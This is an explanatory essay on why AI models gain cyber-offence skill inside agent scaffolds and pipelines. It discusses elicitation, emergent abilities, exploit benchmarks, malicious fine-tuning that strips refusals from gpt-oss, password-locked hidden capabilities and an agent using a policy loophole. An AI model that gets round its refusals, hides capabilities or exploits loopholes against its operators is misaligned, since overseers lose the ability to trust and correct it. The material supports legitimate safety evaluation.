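# Why an ordinary AI model can become a cyber tool inside an autonomous pipeline

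## Models, agents and what counts as a capability

A large language model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot run a program, open a file or contact another computer. Developers therefore connect models to software that can, and the combined system works through long tasks with little supervision. This matters in computer security because people fix faulty programs by reading the code, running it, watching it fail and trying again, and they use the same steps to look for flaws to exploit. Published measurements differ on how much of the resulting skill comes from the model and how much from the software, computing and access around it. The question matters for safety testing because a test has to pick one of the many arrangements that users could build.

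*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the model as the engine of an AI system, and the system as one or more models plus other components, such as a user interface or content filter.

### One request through a bare model

Suppose someone has a small program that averages a list of numbers, and one of its twelve tests fails. They paste the code and the error message into a chat with a model that has no tools, and ask for a fix.

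Software first splits the text into tokens, which are word fragments, each with its own whole number. In Willison's *How coding agents work*, the phrase "the cat sat on the" becomes six whole numbers. The model then computes a likely next token from the tokens so far, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

The model returns text, perhaps an explanation and a corrected function, but nothing changes on the owner's machine. The correction may be wrong, and the model can't run the tests to find out. If the fault is in a second file that the owner forgot to paste, the model can only guess at the contents. The owner has to copy the correction across, run the tests, and come back with the next error message. The model also keeps no memory between calls. As Willison explains, it starts each one from the same blank slate, so the chat software has to resend the whole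 exchange every time.

### The same request through an agent loop

An agent takes over the owner's part of that work. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this. Codex would handle the averaging program roughly as follows.

The owner types the goal "make the tests pass". The software around the model builds a prompt from this goal, some standing instructions, a description of the working folder and a list of tools. A tool is a function that the software runs when the model's output contains a request for it in an agreed format. The model's first output is a request to run the tests. The software runs them, adds the result to the prompt (eleven pass, one fails with a division by zero on an empty list) and queries the model again. The next outputs are requests to read the file and then to edit it so that an empty list gives zero. The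 software runs the tests again at the model's request, and the same test still fails because its author wanted an error message, not a zero. With that result in the prompt, the model outputs a different edit, and all twelve tests pass. The model then produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call, which ends the loop.

The first edit was wrong, as it might have been in the chat window. The loop made a wrong guess matter less, though it didn't make the first guess any more accurate. The test program served as a checker, which is anything that shows the system whether a step succeeded, and the system used the reported failure in its next attempt.

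Every round also lengthens the prompt. A model's context window limits the total number of input and output tokens in one call, and Bolin notes that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Codex handles this through compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it once a set threshold is passed. The agent's memory of earlier steps therefore depends on software outside the model.

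That software is usually called the scaffold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. Many engineers call the same thing a "harness", although *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats harness and scaffold as separate parts. An agent is a model that works inside a scaffold, choosing actions, seeing their results and continuing without a person approving each step. Willison estimates that a basic tool loop takes only a few dozen lines of code, but a good one takes far more work. A loop also cannot make up for a poor model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls harness and scaffold necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent.

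Agents differ widely in what they can access. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts tests by the access they grant, from text alone to a fixed set of tools, then open-ended tools such as code execution, and finally planning with memory that persists between sessions. It warns that a model that is safe when it can only write text may become unsafe once it has tools. An agent's access also depends on how it is set up. In Codex, the sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach, covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

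A pipeline joins several models, agents or ordinary programs in fixed stages, each working on the output of the one before. A company might have a script that collects failing tests overnight, a cheap model that sorts them by likely cause, an agent that attempts repairs and a test program that rejects bad repairs. A pipeline can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and train further. The provider then can't control what other software the model is connected to.

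### Terms from computer security

The crash on an empty list is an ordinary bug. If the averaging program ran behind a public website, and a stranger could bring the site down by submitting an empty list, the bug would also be a vulnerability. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls in its definition of *vulnerability*, so a careless configuration counts too. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to gain unauthorised effects. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines it as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it take different skills, so someone may notice a flaw and never find a way to use it.

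Researchers measure these skills mainly with capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle solved by recovering a hidden string, so scoring only requires checking whether the string is correct. A cyber range is a simulated network where people or agents can safely attempt a multi-step attack, in which compromising one machine is only a step toward reaching the next.

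### Three meanings of "emergent"

Writers on AI and cyber risk often call an ability "emergent", and they use the word for three largely unrelated things.

*Emergence with scale* means that larger models in a family have an ability that smaller ones lack. It concerns only the model, and the section on how larger and newer models gain cyber skills covers it. The section on further training also concerns the model, but it covers changes made after the model is finished.

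A *system-level property* is one that a whole system has but none of its parts has alone. For example, the repair agent's model could not run the tests and its test program could not write code, but together they fixed the fault. The sections on tools, memory and planning, on pipelines of cheap models, on larger budgets, on attackers' operations and on tests of the model alone all concern such properties.

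*Unrequested behaviour* is conduct that nobody asked for. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 had to book a flight within an airline's policy. The model solved the customer's problem through a loophole in the policy, but the run failed the test's constraints. The section on what agents do unasked covers less benign examples.

A pipeline can gain a new ability without any change to its models, so the new ability does not show that a model has crossed some threshold of size. An agent can also cause serious damage by doing exactly what an attacker told it to do, so damage alone is not evidence of unrequested behaviour.

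Many safety tests rely on a related assumption, that a bare model's answers to written questions can predict how an agent built on it would act. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls this assumption "scaffold-generalization" and describes it as strong and unsubstantiated, partly because a model inside a scaffold receives much longer and more complicated input than any questionnaire provides.

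### Capability as a function of four things

People speak of what a model "can do" as though the model had a fixed score. It is more exact to choose a task and write the rate of success on it as

S(M, H, B, E)

where S lies between 0 and 1. M is the model, including any fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data or tasks. H (for harness) is the scaffold, with its prompts, tools, memory and control loop, and in a pipeline it takes in the other stages and the checkers as well. B is the inference budget, the computing allowed while the model works, usually in tokens, with repeated attempts included. E is the environment: which systems lie within reach, what information is available at the start, and what defences are in place. The research scaffold Incalmo changes H, for instance, and the budget studies by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) change B.

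Success has to mean a change in the environment. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* separates the environment's final state from the model's text, because a model can output a message that a flight is booked when no booking exists. It also treats the harness as part of what a test measures, since a restrictive harness can limit the score.

A result that omits H, B or E is hard to use. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim without its set-up is only a claim about a testing configuration. They searched the academic literature for papers that evaluate language models. Among those on reasoning models, which can write out intermediate working before they answer, only 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether that feature was on or off, so readers of the rest cannot tell what B was.

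Security reporting has the same problem. CyberScoop's *Forget the model* describes a test in which the security company Cato Networks connected two OpenAI models to its own harness. Cato reported complete attacks on a simulated target in six scenarios, some in as little as 40 minutes. It gives the harness much of the credit and may well be right, but it was testing its own tool, and the article has no figure for the same models without the harness, so readers can't tell how much the harness contributed.

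S does not split neatly into separate contributions, such as a score for the model multiplied by a score for the scaffold, because the factors interact. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the multiplication with nine factors. If each is at 90% of its best setting, the system retains only 39% of its full capability (0.9 to the ninth power). They add that the factors are not really independent and can compensate for one another. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found such interactions in results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent scores. On one benchmark, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others. Evaluators therefore cannot measure a scaffold's benefit once and add it to the score of the next model.

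### The elicitation gap

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds and groups of models that criticise each other. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute.

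The elicitation gap measures what a test left out. For a user u,

gap(u) = best S(M′, H, B, E) within u's means − S(M, H₀, B₀, E₀)

The second term is the score the tester recorded with their own scaffold, budget and environment. In the first term, M′ is the same model, or a retrained version if the user can retrain it. The gap depends on the user because, as AISI points out, malicious actors vary in technical ability, knowledge of the field and computing resources. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) recorded 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of real software repairs with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. If a tester had stopped at the lower figure, the gap would be about 29 points for a user who could build the better set-up, and perhaps zero for one who could not.

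A recorded score can also overstate what the user would achieve, because the laboratory may allow a budget that no ordinary criminal could afford or run its test on a cyber range without defenders.

The score in the formula is easy to record, but the best S is never known for certain because nobody can try every scaffold. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn previously latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. The study avoids this problem by training models with hidden capabilities that a password reveals, so the experimenters know in advance what there is to find. Ordinary evaluators have to judge which failures a determined user would overcome. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, advises them to sort failures by cause. Under its guidelines, evaluators should fix spurious failures, such as a scaffold bug that cuts off the end of the instructions,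 or count the run as a success. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, should stand if honest efforts at improvement fail. Other failures fall in between because they result from trade-offs. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on one task and do well on another for the same reason. METR describes these guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

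### The central claim and what would refute it

The central claim is that, for a fixed model M, S changes a great deal as H, B and E vary over the range available to real users. An ordinary model may therefore fail a cyber task in a plain test but succeed at it inside a pipeline. The claim would be false if S hardly changed with H, B and E. Any reasonable test of the model would then apply to every system built on it, and studying scaffolds would be a distraction.

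In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested the part about H directly. He ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. One scaffold alternated between reasoning and acting in a simple loop, one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a complete plan before starting. Claude Opus 4.7's scores on the harder questions differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support this.

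The 28-point difference excludes many Opus runs that a software defect spoiled. Counting those runs as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. The simple loop also had a different set of tools from the other two scaffolds. Since tools are part of H, this does not undermine the finding that H matters, but it makes it unclear which part of H caused the difference.

Gundlach and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion, though their evidence is weaker. After controlling for cost and benchmark, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They relied on existing leaderboard entries, most of the scaffolds had been run on only one benchmark, and they call the analysis a first pass.

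The best counterevidence comes from METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. To check whether its general-purpose scaffolds underestimated the models, METR compared them with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, so neither had a clear advantage. For GPT-5, Codex came out ahead in only 14.5%. Raising the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

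This is the kind of result that could refute the claim, and for these two models on these tasks it counts against the idea that a more elaborate scaffold always adds capability. But every scaffold in the comparison was competent, with tools, a loop and millions of tokens available. S may level off among good scaffolds and still drop steeply for weaker ones. Refuting the claim for cyber operations would require finding that a plain chat window, a simple loop and an elaborate pipeline all score about the same on cyber tasks.

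## How larger and newer models gain cyber skills

Developers can also raise S by replacing only the model. Newer models usually score higher on cyber tasks, and sometimes a task that no model could complete in spring can be completed by a new model in autumn. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether such jumps reflect changes in the models themselves or come from the way people score them. The answer affects how much warning a safety test can give.

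### The dispute over emergent abilities

A language model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls along a regular curve as developers add data, computation and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that many skills did not follow such a curve. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

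On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improved only at 68 billion, so the threshold depended on the model as well as the task. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested, so GPT-3's failure did not show a limit of that kind of model.

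Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in prompting techniques. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer beat ordinary prompting only once models reached about 100 billion parameters. In the notation S(M, H, B, E), this change to H did not help until M was large enough.

The best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), argued that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. A test that accepts only an exactly correct sum gives no credit to a model that gets three of four digits right. With metrics that gave partial credit, Quanta Magazine reported, the predicted digits became steadily more accurate as models grew. Schaeffer did not dispute that bigger models are better, but he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

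Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose headline scores were still near chance. But they thought that how the tasks were scored did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly correct.

However, multiple-choice marking is itself all-or-nothing, so Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, used two continuous measures instead. On two multiple-choice exams, they recorded the probability the model assigned to the right answer and the Brier score, which is based on the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Like accuracy, both measures began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. Du and colleagues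 therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size.

A later paper, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), describes many models trained on addition at different sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting numbers and the order of its data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle longer sums and one that mostly could not. Someone who trains a single model at each size may therefore see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise in ability, depending on luck.

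*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that an ability can appear suddenly within a single training run, even when training as a whole goes smoothly. This happened when the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on for the task. The paper used models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. It also cites evidence that the share of successful seeds rises with model size. On this account, a larger model is more likely to acquire an ability, but no particular size guarantees it.

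*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that a task score can jump without a sudden change inside the model, but reports discontinuous behaviour even on continuous measures. The seed experiments also used models far smaller than those used for cyber work, and none of these studies measured a cyber task. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden on a pass-or-fail score and gradual on a finer one, but for security the ability's practical effect matters more than the label.

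### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before. The chance of completing the task is then pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 4-step task | Success on a 32-step task | Average steps completed, out of 32, before the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 81% | 19% | 15.3 |
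| 99% | 96% | 72% | 27.2 |

From the top row to the bottom, the model's error rate per step falls from one in ten to one in a hundred. Its score would roughly triple on a test that gives credit for each completed step, but would rise about twentyfold on a test that counts only finished 32-step tasks. Most of that twentyfold rise would come as the success rate per step goes from 95% to 99%. On the four-step task, the same improvement looks steady.

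Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a case like this one, since nothing sudden happened inside the model. The jump in whole-task success is still real for anyone the task affects. An intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps does not have the data he came for, and a company with such intruders is far safer than one whose attackers finish three times in four. Whole-task success is the right measure of present danger, and success per step gives earlier warning of what may come next, but not of when. Wei and colleagues could see the loss improving in small models but could not predict from it the size at which the headline score would rise.

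The formula depends on the steps being independent and equally hard, but steps in real tasks are neither. If failures cluster so that a model completes every step in 95% of its runs and none in the other 5%, its average reliability per step is 95%, and so is its success rate on the whole task, far above the 19% in the table. A single very hard step can have the opposite effect. With 31 steps at 99% and one at 5%, the model finishes less than 4% of the time, and improving the easy steps hardly helps.

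An error in one step can also make later steps more likely to fail. In tests that the security company Forescout ran in 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro sometimes abandoned its original plan after fixing a minor mistake in a command.

Letting an agent retry failed steps can raise its success rate without any change to the model. Suppose a checker catches every failed step and the agent gets one more attempt with the same odds. A model with 90% reliability per step then completes 99% of steps, because it must fail twice in a row to get stuck. Its success rate on the 32-step task rises from 3% to 72%. The actual gain would be smaller, because real checkers miss errors and second attempts often repeat the first mistake. Still, a jump in a published score could come from a better model, a better scaffold or both, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

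### Cyber skill as a by-product

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it first released only to selected industry partners and open-source developers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and that these skills came from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

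Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to turn flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Anthropic's newer Mythos Preview model produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more.

In another test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program's execution. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at the third and none above it. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at the next two, and took complete control of ten fully patched targets. Gradual gains on individual steps would produce this kind of pattern, in which the hardest results increase proportionally more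 than basic crashes, but the post has no step-by-step data to confirm this.

General training could plausibly improve a model's cyber skills. A programmer who repairs a memory fault has to work out which input triggers it, what the program does next and which data it overwrites, and someone who wants to exploit the fault needs the same knowledge. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that make the model better at patching vulnerabilities also make it better at exploiting them. If they are right, a developer who sets out to build a model that programs better will also get one that writes better exploits, whether or not that was the aim. Chris Rohlf, who writes on software security, had already said in *LLM Emergent Abilities and Weird Machines* (2024) that people discover a model's abilities more than they design them, and that an attacker might discover one first.

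Anthropic's own system card for Mythos Preview partly supports its account, reporting a large improvement over Opus 4.6 on many evaluation benchmarks. But outsiders cannot inspect the training, and even if Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for these skills, the ordinary training data may have included a lot of security material. Cyber skills also do not all improve at the same pace as general coding ability grows. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

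Carlini and colleagues use "emerged" to mean that nobody deliberately trained for these skills, which is different from Wei and colleagues' claim about size. Successive Claude models may differ in their data and training methods as well as their number of parameters, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of these factors. Whether much smaller models could have found the same flaws as Mythos Preview is also disputed, as the section on pipelines of cheap models discusses.

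### Trends that mix models and scaffolds

Other testers have recorded fast improvement. The AI Security Institute says that two years before it tested Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, whereas Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on the institute's vulnerable test networks. It is harder to tell how much of such improvement comes from the models themselves.

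Irregular, a company that tests models for offensive security skills, keeps a private set of self-contained challenges graded easy, medium and hard. Keeping them private makes it unlikely that models were trained on them, which is a known problem with public tests. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports steady improvement on the easy and medium challenges over 18 months. Success on the hard challenges stayed near zero until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late autumn. The hard challenges involve chaining several vulnerabilities, working out undocumented protocols and reasoning about unfamiliar cryptography.

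The gradual rise on easier tasks and the late jump on hard ones resemble the 4-step and 32-step columns of the table. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Irregular does not publish success rates for individual steps, and each point on its curves averages results from the strongest models of that date, run in the scaffolds Irregular used at the time. Irregular attributes the jump to a combination of better reasoning, better-curated training data, and changes in the scaffolding and tools.

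Forescout's two rounds of tests, about a year apart, have a similar problem. Between February and April 2025, Forescout studied more than 50 models by its own count, including 23 sold or shared on criminal forums and similar channels, though it managed to test only 11 of those 23. Two of its four tasks were to spot a known flaw in a short piece of code, with failure rates of 48% and 55%. The other two were to write a working exploit, with failure rates of 66% and 93%. In 2026, Forescout repeated the tasks with eight models. All eight found both flaws, four completed the easier exploit task, and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, completed the harder one.

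The 2025 failure rates and the 2026 results are not directly comparable because Forescout changed both the models and the method. The 2025 group included weak, compressed open-weight models, one of them only 132 megabytes. For 2026, Forescout chose updated versions of its earlier best performers, plus newcomers with good scores on other benchmarks. In 2025, a researcher worked through the exploit tasks with each model by hand, reading error messages and steering it away from dead ends. In 2026, the models ran as agents with access to a terminal and analysis tools, and no person corrected them along the way.

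Five model families appear in Forescout's results for both years, which allows a fairer comparison. On one of the two code-reading tasks, all five 2026 versions gave a fully correct answer, while none of the 2025 versions did. This is good evidence of progress, though the terminal may have helped.

On the harder exploit task, however, the number of these model families that succeeded fell from two in 2025 to one in 2026, even though the models were newer. In 2025 Google's and OpenAI's models both completed the task with a researcher's help. In 2026 Google's newer model failed without that help, OpenAI's refused the task, and only Anthropic's succeeded. Forescout suggests that the researcher's corrections may have kept small errors from derailing the earlier Google model. Losing that help could hide an improvement in the model, just as gaining access to a terminal could make an improvement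 look larger than it is.

Forescout also tried the eight models on a larger program, an older version of the network software OpenNDS in which it had already found serious flaws. Each model had five runs, and only five of the 40 runs found a serious, exploitable flaw. Three of those five were by Opus 4.6, and one of its runs found a flaw that Forescout's analysts had missed. In the other four successful runs, the models found a flaw that was already public and described it in a way that matched the public record but not Forescout's analysis, so they may have been partly recalling that record.

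To isolate the model, a tester has to hold H, B and E fixed. ExploitBench, built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, comes closer to this. It uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and runs every model in the same harness with 300 turns. Programs check each attempt for 16 capabilities, so a model gets credit for partial progress. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress on the intermediate stages inside V8's sandbox, the barrier that confines such flaws. Mythos Preview was the only one that could reliably get past the sandbox. It achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while no other model in the shared harness achieved it on any.

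Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's developers checked the results and transcripts. All the models used the same harness, so the differences in their results are good evidence that the model matters a great deal. Some of those differences are steep even though the test gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring of the whole task cannot explain them. However, each of the 16 checks is still pass or fail, which could hide smoother progress.

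The scaffold still made a difference. One other model on the public scoreboard achieved full code execution on two of the 41 vulnerabilities, but only in a proprietary scaffold.

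## How further training changes a finished model

Developers keep training their models after finishing them, and anyone with a copy of the parameters can do the same. M in S(M, H, B, E) may therefore change while the model's name and size stay the same. The extra training may add a skill, make an existing skill more reliable, or change which requests the model refuses. A single before-and-after score doesn't separate these effects.

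### Examples and checkable answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects requests paired with good answers and adjusts the model's parameters to make those answers more likely. For an agent, an answer may be the full record of another model completing a task, including every command and its result.

Reinforcement learning needs no sample answers. The model attempts a task several times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the outputs from successful attempts more likely. This suits tasks whose results a program can verify, including many security tasks, where the program can check whether the model found the correct hidden string. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce, so developers often begin with supervised training on sample answers.

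### New skill or more reliable skill

Researchers give a model many tries at each problem to help determine whether training taught it a new skill or made it more reliable at one it already had. If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. If training raises p to 50%, the improvement can seem like a new skill on a test with one try per problem, even though a patient user could probably have got the answer from the old version. If p had been zero before training, however, no number of tries would have helped.

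*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its first-try success rate by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved within 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The training had made the model more likely to give answers it already favoured, and it stopped producing some rarer correct ones.

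Other work mostly points the same way. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes findings that base models, the versions before reinforcement learning, catch up with the trained versions when both get enough tries. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count on two sets of mathematics problems. With up to 1,024 tries, the trained model could solve only 0 to 1% of the problems that made up these sets without the base model also being able to solve them.

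Some researchers disagree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model trained on sub-tasks it can already solve learns to combine them into chains of reasoning that the base model did not produce. Its evidence is experiments on artificial tasks in which the many-tries score rose substantially. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve if the developer chooses and orders the training problems well.

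Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and puzzles. Even if training only makes old skills more reliable, that would still be a concern for cyber operations. As calculated earlier, a rise from 90% to 99% reliability per step turns a 32-step task from a rare success into a likely one. The value of extra reliability also depends on whether the attacker can retry. Someone who searches a downloaded program for flaws can fail hundreds of times in private, so extra reliability mostly saves money. On a live system, where each failure may raise an alarm, it may determine whether the attack works.

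### Refusals that look like inability

Developers train most public models to refuse some requests, and a refusal on a test counts as a failure. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of the 40 tasks (27.5%) in Cybench, a public set of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, when given ten tries at each. It solved none of the hard ones. The report notes several "soft refusals", in which the model gave general advice on approaching a task without carrying out the steps itself, and suggests that these may have contributed to its failure on the hard tasks.

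If so, training away the refusals would close part of the gap without teaching the model any new skill. A tester who wants to know what a model could do for an attacker therefore has to remove the refusals first and then see whether training for skill adds anything. OpenAI did both with gpt-oss before releasing it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't take them back. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that determined attackers would retrain the released version rather than use it as is. The team, all at OpenAI, decided to do this first and called the method malicious fine-tuning.

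The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss-120b for biology and for cyber operations. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while its scores on general tests held up.

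For the cyber version, the team used capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions. It trained the model on the easier ones and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. A challenge in that test counted as solved if at least one of 12 tries succeeded. The team also used five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. The model had a basic scaffold with a terminal, standard security tools and a web browser, and the team blocked sites that contained solutions.

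The study's only comparison model for cyber was o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The study compared gpt-oss with other developers' open-weight models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, only on biology, so no cyber results support its conclusion that gpt-oss did not substantially advance the open-weight frontier. The study also had no human baseline for cyber, though the team expected that a professional could complete all five ranges and most of the challenges.

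The extra training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the gap with o3 at 3 percentage points, though it covers the release version and the study used a near-final one. No model completed any cyber range unaided. The study's wording implies that some runs with hints succeeded, but the model card reports no successes.

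Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised training on a stronger model's solutions, and a scaffold that generated several next actions and had the model pick one. None of the additional methods gained more than four points. They fitted a curve to the results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced group working offline might be able to make that many tries, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unseen on a live system.

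The researchers explained the small gain by comparing it with biology, where most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. On the cyber tests, the original model never refused and seldom benefited from the browser. The soft refusals on Cybench suggest that the absence of refusals may depend on the test, or on what a tester counts as refusing. Most failures had little to do with security, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools, or abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, so further training on security puzzles had less to correct. This fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, in which cyber skill grew out of general improvements, though neither company's evidence rules out other explanations.

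The study lists reasons it may have fallen short of the maximum. The training data were fairly small and patchy, with many cryptography puzzles and no real, previously unknown flaws. The scaffold was simple, although other researchers had raised scores with scaffolds that track progress and delegate work to other agents. More training on general text might also have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not. The scores were also noisy, with margins of error of several points on some tests.

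The scaffold is the most serious of these limits. A poor scaffold would have held back o3 as well, so the comparison could still show that gpt-oss was weaker, but not how well either would perform in a good pipeline. METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted 11. The company declined to apply a best-of-several scaffold to every test because it expected limited gains. The model card describes the scores on the professional challenges as likely lower bounds. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High, and the study contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

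### Small models trained in working environments

A narrower task and a weaker starting model gave a very different result at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to gain full administrator rights on Linux machines where it already had an ordinary user account. To do this, the agent had to find and exploit a misconfiguration. The training machines were real systems running in isolated containers, so a program could check whether the agent had succeeded.

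The team then ran the model ten times on each of 12 test machines. A round was one call to the model plus any commands it requested. Each run could last up to 60 rounds, but the main score counted only successes within the first 20. The original model scored 40.8%. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 93.3%. A larger sibling model, with 14 billion parameters and no such training, scored 51.7%, so training improved the score more than size did here.

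None of the test machines repeated the passwords, file locations or other particulars used in training, but ten of the 12 had a type of weakness that the model had practised on. The team deliberately left one type out of training, and the results for it are very different:

| Model | Trained for this task | Success, all 12 machines | Success, withheld type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B after supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 79.2% | 0 of 10 |
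| Qwen3 4B after reinforcement learning | Yes | 93.3% | 2 of 10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | 80.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 100% | 10 of 10 |

All eight of the final model's failures were on the withheld type. It identified the weakness each time but did not complete the takeover within 20 rounds. Normann and colleagues suggest that the base model lacked knowledge of the technology involved, and that reinforcement learning tends to amplify behaviour a model already has. Gemma's success without special training supports this explanation. The evidence is limited because only one type was withheld, but it suggests that the training made the model reliable on the types it was trained on without making it better at attacks in general.

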